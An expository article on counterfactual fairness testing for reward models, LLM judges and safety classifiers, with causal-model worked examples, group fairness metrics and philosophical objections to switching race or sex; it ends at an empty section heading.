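# Counterfactual fairness tests for reward models and other learned graders

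## What does each kind of fairness test compare?

Fairness tests for automated decisions differ in which decisions they compare. A group comparison measures how average scores, pass rates or error rates differ between groups of people. Situation testing compares the decisions that similar people inside and outside a group received. Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person received with the one that same person would have received if a protected attribute had been different. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or gender, that should not affect the decision. Much of this work developed around loans, hiring, insurance and criminal justice. Researchers now run similar tests on graders, which are learned models that score, rank or flag text.

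### What graders take in and put out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which stands in for something like helpfulness or safety. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, describe where the number comes from: annotators, typically crowd workers, look at two responses to one prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the model on many such choices. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the usual training loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

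−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response under one prompt does not change the loss, so scores under two different prompts need not share a scale.

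A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate or compare responses. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training reward models that write out their judgments, notes that such judges get no training for the task and follow no structured protocol, which leaves them prone to stylistic shortcuts. Judges can also count as reward models. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), divides reward models into discriminative ones, which output a single number, and generative ones, which output a written critique or the probabilities of particular words. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), counts the judge as the most common generative kind. The form of the output matters more to a fairness test than the grader's name, because even a small bias shifts a numerical score, but a bias in a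 verdict is visible only when the verdict changes.

Safety classifiers have a narrower task, which *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes as a bounded labelling decision, such as whether an input is harmful or whether a model complied with a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, checks a user's prompt before it reaches the main language model and returns a safe or unsafe verdict, with a score for each category of harm. The surrounding application may then let the prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. Applications can apply different thresholds to the same scores, so a given bias may block people in one application and have no noticeable effect in another.

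### How a biased grade spreads

When an application uses a grade to block text, the harm is direct: somebody's request fails. Training spreads a bias less visibly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) follows a systematic shift in annotators' preferences through the stages. The shift enters the reward model when developers fit it to the annotators' choices. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from the original model π₀, and the ideal result is

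π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that a response gets δ more points than it deserves. Its odds against any correctly scored response to the same prompt then go up by a factor of exp(δ/λ). With δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 the factor is about 2.7; halve the penalty and it is about 7.4. How large the effect is in real systems the paper leaves unmeasured.

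In an experiment from autumn 2026, reported in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues tested how much bias in preference labels carries over to fine-tuned models. The task was to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns the researchers varied. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards the gender stereotype, fitted reward models to the labels, and used the reward models to pick the responses for fine-tuning. With ordinary neural reward models, the fine-tuned models' job recommendations became substantially more stereotyped as the share of flipped labels grew. So did their film recommendations, although the fine-tuning covered only jobs. Reward models that add up scores on an explicit rubric passed on much less of the bias.

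Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used an existing reward model to score identical responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in one demographic word. The same response scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and about 0.24 higher for "male" instead of "female". Most of that difference cannot affect the trained model, because their training method compares responses only within a prompt and a constant advantage cancels. It would not cancel if somebody used the raw score as a cut-off. Training does pass on a smaller bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, that a response earns under the prompt it was written for. This bonus rewards a model for tailoring its answers to the group. They found that training on the reward made their model more helpful but also widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions.

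Training does not always make bias worse, though. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent in the responses of OpenAI's models after reinforcement learning than before it. The results probably differ partly because the Meta team started with a model they had fine-tuned on conversations without any reference to people, and it had little bias to lose. The two teams also measured different things.

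### Whose attribute is at stake

At least three people can have an attribute that wrongly changes a grade: the writer of the graded text, the user whose prompt led to it, and the person it describes. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for conversation, between the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the gender of the person spoken about. It was right 70% of the time on that task, but 44% of the time when they tested it on the gender of the person spoken to.

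Who fills each role depends on the grader. A reward model usually scores text by a language model, which has no race or gender of its own, so the relevant people are the user and anyone the response mentions. When a safety classifier screens prompts, the author is the user. When a recruiter uses a judge to rank cover letters, the author is an applicant and the user is the recruiter. Sometimes several people are relevant, as in Eloundou and colleagues' example of Lakisha, who asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily. They call fairness towards Lakisha first-person fairness, and fairness towards people whom a system ranks or assesses, such as loan applicants, third-person fairness. Either woman's name could affect a grader's score for the letter, so a test that varies only Lakisha's would miss an effect of Emily's.

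### Attributes of people and attributes of texts

Graders can also respond to spurious attributes, which are properties of a text rather than a person, such as length, that affect the grade but aren't part of what it should measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies one source of the length effect. Longer responses are over-represented among those that annotators choose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related bias in every reward model examined, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter that bias, favoured short answers and scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

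Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list length, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) together, as correlations that reward models exploit. There is a good reason to treat them alike. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the text as it would have been had the attribute Z taken the value z, all else fixed, and ask that a predictor f satisfy

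f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

The condition is the same whatever Z is. If Z is the cuisine in a restaurant review, "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" must get the same sentiment score. If Z is a protected attribute, Veitch and colleagues point out, the condition is counterfactual fairness. So a paired test, in which a grader scores two versions of a text that are meant to differ only in a chosen attribute, might work for both cases. The two cases can be close. Dialect, for example, is a property of the text, but in the case of African American Language, which Mire and colleagues study, it is also tied to the writer's race.

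People still have to decide which attributes a grader should ignore, because the test cannot determine that. Length carries some information about quality, and on some prompts annotators have good reason to prefer the longer answer. Gender is relevant when a prompt asks for notable female film-makers. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The two prompts warranted the same response in 1,737 pairs and different responses in 379, while either was acceptable in the remaining 466.

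### Comparing groups

The standard group metrics need three quantities. Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1. Let Ŷ be the grader's decision, with 1 for a text that passes, and let Y be the correct decision, with 1 for a text that deserves to pass. Demographic parity requires equal pass rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the correct decision into account. Equalized odds requires

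P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

and equality of opportunity requires this only for y = 1. For a safety classifier, equality of opportunity means that harmless texts from both groups face the same risk of a wrongful block. Equalized odds adds that harmful texts from both groups have the same chance of slipping through. The idea extends to scores: if the score is independent of A once Y is known, every cut-off satisfies equalized odds.

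Equalized odds and demographic parity can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose each group has 1,000 prompts, of which 900 in group 0 and 800 in group 1 are harmless. A perfect classifier passes exactly the harmless prompts. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, since the pass rates are 90% and 80%. A second classifier passes 800 of the harmless prompts from group 0 and 800 prompts chosen at random from group 1. The pass rates are equal, so demographic parity holds, but the classifier blocks about 160 harmless prompts in group 1 and passes about 160 harmful ones. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect predictor and can allow careful selection in one group alongside careless selection in the other.

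Metrics such as equalized odds depend heavily on the label, Y. For a reward model, the only available Y is often a human preference, and if the annotators were biased, a grader that copies their preferences exactly still satisfies equalized odds. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) raise the same concern in *Counterfactual Fairness* about predicting crime from arrest records, where the label partly reflects where the police were looking.

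### Comparing individuals, and leaving the attribute out

Individual fairness drops the groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people get similar decisions. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, let D measure the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and let d(x, y) say how different two people are for the task at hand. The requirement is

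D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

If two applicants are 0.05 apart under d and D is the statistical distance, their chances of passing may differ by at most five percentage points. The test therefore depends on how d is defined, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing it publicly. Justifying d looks even harder for text, because deciding how far apart two essays are takes most of the judgement needed to grade them.

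Fairness through unawareness requires only that the decision make no explicit use of A. But other features are often enough to predict A. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. Omitting A can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer who wants to predict accidents, where aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, an insurer who uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving aggressiveness.

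Text usually has no separate field to leave out. A grader that reads only an essay meets the formal definition of unawareness because it isn't given the writer's gender, but the wording may reveal it. A classifier by Dinan and colleagues identified the speaker's gender 78% of the time on sentences that crowd workers had rewritten from a man's or a woman's perspective. Deleting names and pronouns would leave the rest of the wording in place.

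Individual fairness is hard to apply without an agreed measure of similarity, and unawareness guarantees little, so group comparisons are the natural fallback in practice. Hardt and colleagues themselves proved a limit on these comparisons. They constructed two scenarios. In the first, the best score draws directly on the protected attribute or a surrogate for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, it draws only on something that itself predicts the outcome, such as income. The joint distribution of score, attribute and correct outcome is identical in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell the scenarios apart. A group comparison can show that averages differ, but if a classifier blocks one woman's prompt, the averages may not show whether it would have passed had a man sent it.

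## How does abduction-action-prediction test a single grade?

To find out whether a woman's blocked prompt would have passed if a man had sent it, an auditor needs an account of how the sender's gender affects the prompt and how the prompt affects the grade. A structural causal model describes these effects with equations. Three steps, called abduction, action and prediction, use the equations to answer the question for that one prompt. The answer is only as accurate as the equations, and with text, the doubtful equations are the ones that describe how the sender affects the wording.

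### Structural causal models and interventions

Kusner and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and define a causal model as three sets, (U, V, F). V contains the observable variables, such as a writer's group, the formality of the text and its score. U contains background variables, which nothing in V causes. F contains one function for each observable variable, which gives its value from its direct causes (its parents) and from background terms:

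Vᵢ = fᵢ( parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ )

Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal graph. The graph may not contain loops, so anyone who knows the background terms can compute every other variable by following the arrows. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it along the arrows.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) reads these equations as assignments, with the cause on the right and the effect on the left. Suppose a letter's formality F depends on the writer's group A through F = 60 − 10A + U. We can solve this equation for A, but that doesn't mean editing the letter changes the writer's group.

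An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. If an editor sets the formality of a letter to 65, the writer's group no longer affects its formality, but formality still affects the score.

### Pearl's three levels

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another. For example, sales records show whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as by doubling the price. Sales records alone do not show this, because customers may have behaved differently when prices rose in the past. A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), concerns what would have happened in a particular case if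 something had been different, given what did happen. An example is what Joe, who had two years of college and earns a certain salary, would earn if he had finished.

Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Even a perfect experiment does not answer a counterfactual question, because nobody can go back and observe the patients who took a drug without it. A structural causal model, however, determines the quantities at all three levels (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, 2026).

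Comparing grades across groups measures an association. Assigning names to prompts at random and comparing the average scores would measure the effect of an intervention, which is an improvement. But Kusner and colleagues point out that the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half of the people and strong favouritism towards the other half. Their criterion is therefore at the third level, that of counterfactuals.

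### The definition

With A and Ŷ as before, let X be the other observed facts about the person. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for any x and a,

P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A can take. The subscript A←a′ means that a′ has replaced the equation for A. What stands after the bar is the same on both sides: it is the evidence about the actual person, including their actual group. Only the subscript differs.

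The definition compares probabilities because the evidence may leave U uncertain and the decision itself may involve chance. Kusner and colleagues also consider a stricter version in which the two decisions must match with probability one. They prefer the weaker version, partly because it isn't clear that independent randomness in a decision is unfair.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge model scores cover letters. Q is the quality of the letter, F its formality and R its score. A is 1 for writers from a group whose members tend to write less formally, and 0 for everyone else. U stands for whatever else makes one writer more formal than another, such as habit or the care taken over this letter. The equations are

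Q = 70
F = 60 − 10A + U
R = 0.5Q + 0.5F

and a letter passes at 65. An author with A = 1 submits a letter with F = 55. It scores 35 + 27.5 = 62.5 and fails.

**Abduction** infers the background terms from the evidence. In general, it updates a prior distribution over U on what is known about the case. Here the evidence determines U exactly, because 55 = 60 − 10 + U gives U = 5. The author writes five points more formally than is typical of the group.

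**Action** replaces the equation for A with A = 0. The other equations stay as they were.

The **prediction** step recomputes everything downstream, with U still at 5. Formality becomes F = 60 + 5 = 65. The score becomes R = 35 + 32.5 = 67.5, which is a pass, so the judge is not counterfactually fair to this author.

If one sets A to 0 but holds the letter fixed, the score remains 62.5, because A does not appear in the equation for R. An auditor who changed only a "group" field in the applicant's file would therefore find no effect. Comparing the applicant with a real one who has A = 0 and an equally formal letter would not help either. That second applicant also scores 62.5, but has U = −5 and so is less formal than is typical of their group. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing people who match on X but differ on A is not the same as changing A for one person, because such people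 usually also differ in their background terms.

The judge takes five points from every author with A = 1, but this changes the decision only when U is between 0 and 10. An author with U = −4 scores 58 and would score 63 with A = 0, failing either way. An author with U = 12 scores 66 and would score 71 with A = 0, passing either way. All three authors lose five points, but only the one with U between 0 and 10 would win an appeal about the decision.

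The result also depends on the assumed effect of A on formality. If the effect were c points rather than 10, the counterfactual score would be 62.5 + c/2, which is a pass only if c is at least 5. An auditor cannot determine c from the letter alone. They could estimate it from the difference in average formality between the two groups, but this assumes that the groups do not differ in any other cause of formality.

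The counterfactual world need not keep all of U. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, infer only a stable trait, such as a student's ability, and draw the remaining noise afresh because it represents outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. Suppose the author's other letters show that 3 of the 5 points are habit and 2 were luck on the day. With fresh luck E, the author would score 66.5 + 0.5E in the world where A = 0 and pass if E is at least −3. In the world where A = 1, the author would score 61.5 + 0.5E and pass if E is at least 7. The test then compares the probabilities of passing in the two worlds. This seems reasonable for judging a grader's policy, but for a complaint about one letter, keeping the original luck seems closer to the question being asked.

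### The red car and the lemma

The same steps show precisely what goes wrong for the insurer who prices by the colour of the car. Let A be race, U aggressive driving, X the preference for red cars and Y the accident rate. Kusner and colleagues take the linear model

X = αA + βU,  Y = γU.

Fitting Y to X alone by least squares gives the predictor λX, with

λ = βγ·v_U / (α²·v_A + β²·v_U)

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. Abduction recovers U, action changes A by one unit, and the prediction moves by λα although the person drives exactly as before. With α = β = 1, γ = 2, v_U = 1 and v_A = 0.25 (two groups of equal size), λ is 1.6, so belonging to the group that likes red cars adds 1.6 to the predicted accident rate. Fitting Y to both X and A gives

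(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

which with these numbers is 2X − 2A = 2U. The influence of race on colour cancels, and the prediction no longer changes with race.

Adding the attribute to the inputs works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it does not always work. In Kusner and colleagues' arrest-records example, the neighbourhood X depends on race and also affects the label. If Y = γU + θX, the same regression leaves a term αθA in the prediction. Reward models trained on the choices of biased annotators have a similar problem.

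More generally, their first lemma shows that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. This holds because replacing the equation for A can change only the descendants of A, so everything else keeps its distribution, and so does any function of it. In the cover-letter example, a grader that used only quality would meet this condition.

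The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The red-car predictor 2X − 2A is fair even though it uses a descendant of race. Likewise, the corrected grader 0.5Q + 0.5(F + 10A) gives our author 67.5 in both worlds. But it gives 62.5 to the applicant with A = 0 whose letter has the same quality and formality, and people who think a grade should depend only on the text will object to that.

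Under the lemma, a predictor could also use the race of a person's mother and still meet the definition, because a person's race does not cause their mother's race. Kusner and colleagues attribute this odd result to an incomplete list of protected attributes, and say the list should normally include the causes of each attribute on it.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from the entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected all three academic measures, so they had to construct the unaffected variables that the lemma requires.

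One predictor, Fair K, assumes an unobserved variable K, the student's knowledge, that is independent of race and sex. In the causal graph, K, race and sex all affect LSAT, GPA and the first-year grade. The researchers fitted this model, inferred a distribution over K for each student, and predicted the grade from K alone. The other predictor, Fair Add, makes the stronger assumption that each academic measure is a sum of effects of race and sex plus an error term independent of both. The researchers predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then used only the residuals as inputs to Fair Add. These residuals correspond to U = 5 in the cover-letter example.

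To test two ordinary predictors, the researchers assumed that the graph with K was correct. They generated data with the students' actual race and sex, generated it again with either race or sex changed, and compared the distributions of predicted grades.

| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) | Effect of changing race | Effect of changing sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 | Predictions shift | Little or none |
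| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 | Predictions shift, but less | Little or none |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 | None, if its model is right | None, if its model is right |
| Fair Add | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 | None, if its model is right | None, if its model is right |

Both ordinary predictors failed for race and passed for sex. They passed for sex because the fitted weights for men and women were similar (0.93 and 1.06 on GPA, 1.1 and 1.1 on LSAT), so changing a student's sex hardly changed the inputs. A predictor can therefore pass because the attribute has little influence in the population tested, even if it is built the same way as one that fails. The same predictor might fail at a school where sex affected grades more.

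The experiment assumes that law-school grades arise as the graph describes, and does not test this. The fair predictors pass because of how the researchers built them, and the test of the other two relies on the graph being correct. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice in causal inference, where researchers usually assess methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. That seems fair for a demonstration, but an auditor who wanted to accuse a law school of discrimination would need independent evidence for the graph.

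The fair predictors' error is about 5% (Fair Add) and 6% (Fair K) higher than the full predictor's. These figures somewhat overstate the loss in accuracy because error is measured against the first-year grade, which the researchers themselves regard as biased. Part of the full predictor's advantage comes from predicting that bias.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the smallest possible cost. They assume two groups, a background term U independent of the attribute, and observed features from which one can recover U exactly once A is known. Under squared error, perfect counterfactual fairness then adds at least

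σ_A² · E_U[ ( E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0] )² ]

where σ_A² is the variance of A. The bracket is the difference that the attribute makes to the outcome for people with the same background. In the red-car example it is zero, so fairness is free. If the attribute changes the true outcome by 5 points and the groups are equally large, the cost is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 in squared error, and cleverer modelling cannot reduce it.

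Their best fair predictor averages the best unrestricted predictions for the actual case and its counterfactual, weighted by group size. The same averaging makes any existing predictor counterfactually fair, if the counterfactual is right. With equal groups, our author's grades of 62.5 and 67.5 become 65 in both worlds, which is just enough to pass.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

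Counterfactual fairness as defined so far forbids every route from the attribute to the decision, which is sometimes too strict. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men, mainly because they tended to apply to more competitive departments. Many people would accept a gap caused by the applicants' choice of department, but not a gap between men and women who apply to the same department.

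Kilbertus and colleagues offer two ways of drawing the line. A sceptic forbids every route from A to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way we accept, such as department choice. Someone with a more benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if

P( R | do(P = p) ) = P( R | do(P = p′) )

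for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. This is a condition at Pearl's second level, on the population and not on one person. It has a practical attraction, since it is hard even to say what an intervention on someone's race would be, whereas anyone can change a name on a letter.

The choice of resolving variables can by itself determine whether a score counts as discriminatory. In the cover-letter example, A affects the score only through formality. If the job is writing formal letters, formality may well count as resolving, which would make the effect unobjectionable, but the same equations describe discrimination if the job is driving a van.

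In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) apply such distinctions to one person. They require the decision to be the same as it would have been if the attribute had differed only along the unfair routes. Abduction works as before. The action step sets A to its baseline value only on the unfair arrows, and prediction recomputes the variables that depend on it. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points of formality come from the type of letter that group members tend to choose, and 4 come from dialect. An auditor who accepts only the first effect would raise F from 55 to 59, so the score would rise to 64.5 and the author would still fail.

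When one variable affects another, the bookkeeping takes more care. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) writes one such case as

Ŷ( a′, X₁(a′, X₂(a)), X₂(a) )

Here X₂ is an acceptable influence, so it keeps its value under the actual attribute a. X₁ is not acceptable, so the auditor recomputes it under a′, using the unchanged X₂. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the general procedure, which computes the variables in causal order, using a′ along the chosen routes and a everywhere else. Choosing all routes gives ordinary counterfactual fairness.

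Chiappa and Gillam tested their version on the Berkeley data, which cover 4,526 applicants, with admission rates of 45.5% for men and 30.4% for women. The whole gap in these data comes through department choice, so they altered the records to add direct discrimination against women. A predictor that used both the direct route and department choice was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department choice was 67.9% accurate. Their method reached 67.1%, close to what a predictor can achieve without the direct route. The test favoured their method because they had added the discrimination themselves and knew which route to remove.

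They also describe how the method can fail. If the equations are wrong, for example because they leave out a non-linear effect of the attribute, abduction pushes the missing effect into the background terms. The supposedly neutral U then carries information about the group into the counterfactual world. One can check for this by comparing the inferred background terms between groups. Chiappa and Gillam add a penalty during training that pulls these distributions together, but it can remove too much information. On census data about income, accuracy after the correction fell from 81.7% early in training to 74.0% at the end, no better than a dummy classifier.

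### What is different about a learned grader

In the law-school study, the researchers had to guess every arrow in the causal model, including those into the first-year grade. Someone auditing a human admissions officer would also have to model how the officer decides. An auditor of a learned grader can instead run it on any text, including text written only for the audit, so the causal model's last equation, which gives the grade, doesn't have to be estimated.

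Some graders are random. A language-model judge that samples its answers may give different verdicts on the same letter in two runs, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of unfairness. But the auditor can run the judge a hundred times on each version of the letter and compare the pass rates. The definition requires this comparison of distributions. The auditor could not do this with a human officer, who would remember the letter.

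The auditor does not know how the attribute shapes the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) note in *RATE* that a dataset normally contains only one of the two versions that the comparison needs. In the cover-letter example, an auditor could rewrite the letter to a formality of 65 and observe the score of 67.5, but running the judge cannot show that this author would have written at a formality of 65. Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of such errors on their averaging method. If the reconstructed case is off by at most ε, and the predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, the remaining unfairness is at most Lε on average. For the cover-letter judge, L is 0.5, so the bound is half of ε. A neural network that reacts sharply to small changes of wording has a large L, so the bound guarantees little.

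Full abduction looks out of reach for ordinary text, because the background terms would have to cover topic, writing quality, tone and much else. Veitch and colleagues call listing all such variables a "herculean task". They instead divide a text by its causal relations and single out the part that the attribute does not influence. A grader is invariant to the attribute exactly when it depends on that part alone. This condition resembles the one in the lemma about non-descendants, but it is necessary as well as sufficient. It does not show an auditor which words in a given letter belong to that part.

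Researchers who test graders mostly skip abduction. Demir and colleagues build both prompts of a pair from one template T(C, a), where a is the demographic expression and C is all the other content. They hold C fixed, so they don't need to infer the background. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), an audit of language models that assess call-centre transcripts, states that such a test measures consistency under controlled edits, not a formal causal property. The two differ when the attribute influences more of the text than the edit does. For example, if somebody changed only the name at the foot of our author's letter, its formality would stay at 55 and the judge would return 62.5 again.

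## What else should change when a protected attribute changes?

The cover letter's two counterfactual scores are both correct. The score of 62.5, with only the name changed, comes from an attribute-only change, which alters the attribute (or a sign of it, such as a name) and nothing else. The score of 67.5, with the letter's formality recomputed as well, comes from a change with consequences, which also alters whatever the attribute influences.

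Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the difference with a university that grants tenure based only on publication count. Clara, a mother with 12 papers, is denied tenure and complains of discrimination. Mike also has 12 papers and was also denied, so comparing her with him defeats her complaint. But parenthood tends to take more research time from women in academia than from men. If Clara published six fewer papers because of it, the right comparison might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat the choice between the two comparisons as a normative one about who counts as similar to Clara, and they do not say which is better.

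Courts and experimenters have mostly used the attribute-only change. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination, in which the Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

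### A new name or a new essay

Suppose that a judge model scores a school essay by a student called Jamal, who wrote it partly in African American Language. The score is

R = C + 2J − 6D

where C is the quality of the content (70 for this essay), J is 1 if the name on the essay is Jamal and 0 if it is Greg, and D is 1 if the essay contains features of the dialect. An auditor estimates how Jamal would have written if he had grown up in a white family, with the same argument and examples but without the dialect. There are then four versions to score.

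| Name on the essay | Essay as written | Essay as he would have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 66 | 72 |
| Greg | 64 | 70 |

Swapping the name alone lowers the score from 66 to 64, so the judge seems to favour Jamal slightly. Changing both the name and the dialect raises it from 66 to 70, so the total effect is a four-point penalty for him. If the pass mark is 68, he fails under either name with the essay he wrote, but would have passed with the essay in the other dialect. An auditor who ran only the name swap would get the direction of the total effect wrong.

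The name swap is still the right test for a developer who wants to know whether the judge reacts to names. It requires no causal model, and anyone can repeat it. Testing a student's complaint that the judge marks down the way people in his community write requires also changing the consequences of the attribute. This is much harder, because the right-hand column depends on a guess about an essay nobody wrote. A different upbringing might also have given Jamal a different school, different examples and a different opinion on the essay question. As the auditor changes more of these, it becomes less clear that the result is still Jamal's essay.

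### The objection that there is nothing separate to switch

Some critics object to more than the guesswork. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because it misunderstands what race is. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy goes around New York in white make-up and gets a free newspaper.

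Statisticians had already objected that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a decision. Two of them, James Greiner and Donald Rubin, answered that an experimenter can change the race that the decision-maker perceives. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can get around the practical difficulty, and objects on other grounds. The argument, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop for causal graphs, goes roughly as follows:

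1. A counterfactual test shows racial discrimination only if it changes race alone and the outcome changes as a result.
2. A causal model can represent such a change only if it is modular, meaning that one can intervene on each variable separately and leave the other mechanisms as they were.
3. Race and sex are social categories. They consist partly of the traits, practices and meanings that causal models draw as their effects.
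4. Nobody can change a category separately from the things it consists of.
5. Causal models of this kind therefore cannot represent discrimination by race or sex.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which distinguishes causing something from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw and the break are separate events. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, so it doesn't cause summer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism. Suppose we draw an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday" and then intervene so that all Catholics go to a synagogue on Saturday instead. In a modular model, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects, which is hard to believe. They see the same mistake in the graph of Berkeley admissions, where an arrow runs from sex to choice of department. In their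 view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so sex and choice of department are not separate things.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept the third premise because discrimination would otherwise make little sense as a special wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but no society needs a law against it. Sex is different because so many social arrangements depend on it. This account of why sex and race matter seems right, but it does not show that every trait associated with a group is part of the category, and they leave open how to tell which traits are. Mossé and colleagues point out that some people who regard race as socially constructed still think that only appearance and ancestry determine a person's race. On that view, dialect is an effect of race, so a causal arrow from race to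 dialect is legitimate.

The objection matters in practice even for a simple name swap. Kohler-Hausmann notes that an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently for two applicants, because segregation has left black and white neighbourhoods with schools of different average quality. In the essay example, features of African American Language might look like errors or imitation under the name Greg, and a judge that reacted to the mismatch might give that version 60 instead of 64. The effect of the name would then depend on the essay's dialect. An auditor can detect this by scoring all four combinations of name and dialect, but not by scoring a single pair.

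Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by reviewing theories of race. Sceptics think that races do not exist, so there is nothing to switch. Constructivists, as Kasirzadeh and Smart understand them, keep the concept of race to fight injustice and cannot vary it in isolation from that purpose. The remaining view, that race is a set of biological attributes, would permit a switch but is scientifically outdated. The argument about constructivists seems too quick, since one can hold that race is a product of history and still ask how a grader would treat someone whom that history had placed in a different racial group. Kasirzadeh and Smart are more cautious than Kohler-Hausmann in that they do not rule out counterfactual tests, but they want anyone who uses one to say what they take race to be and why the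 imagined world counts as similar to the real one.

### How far the replies go

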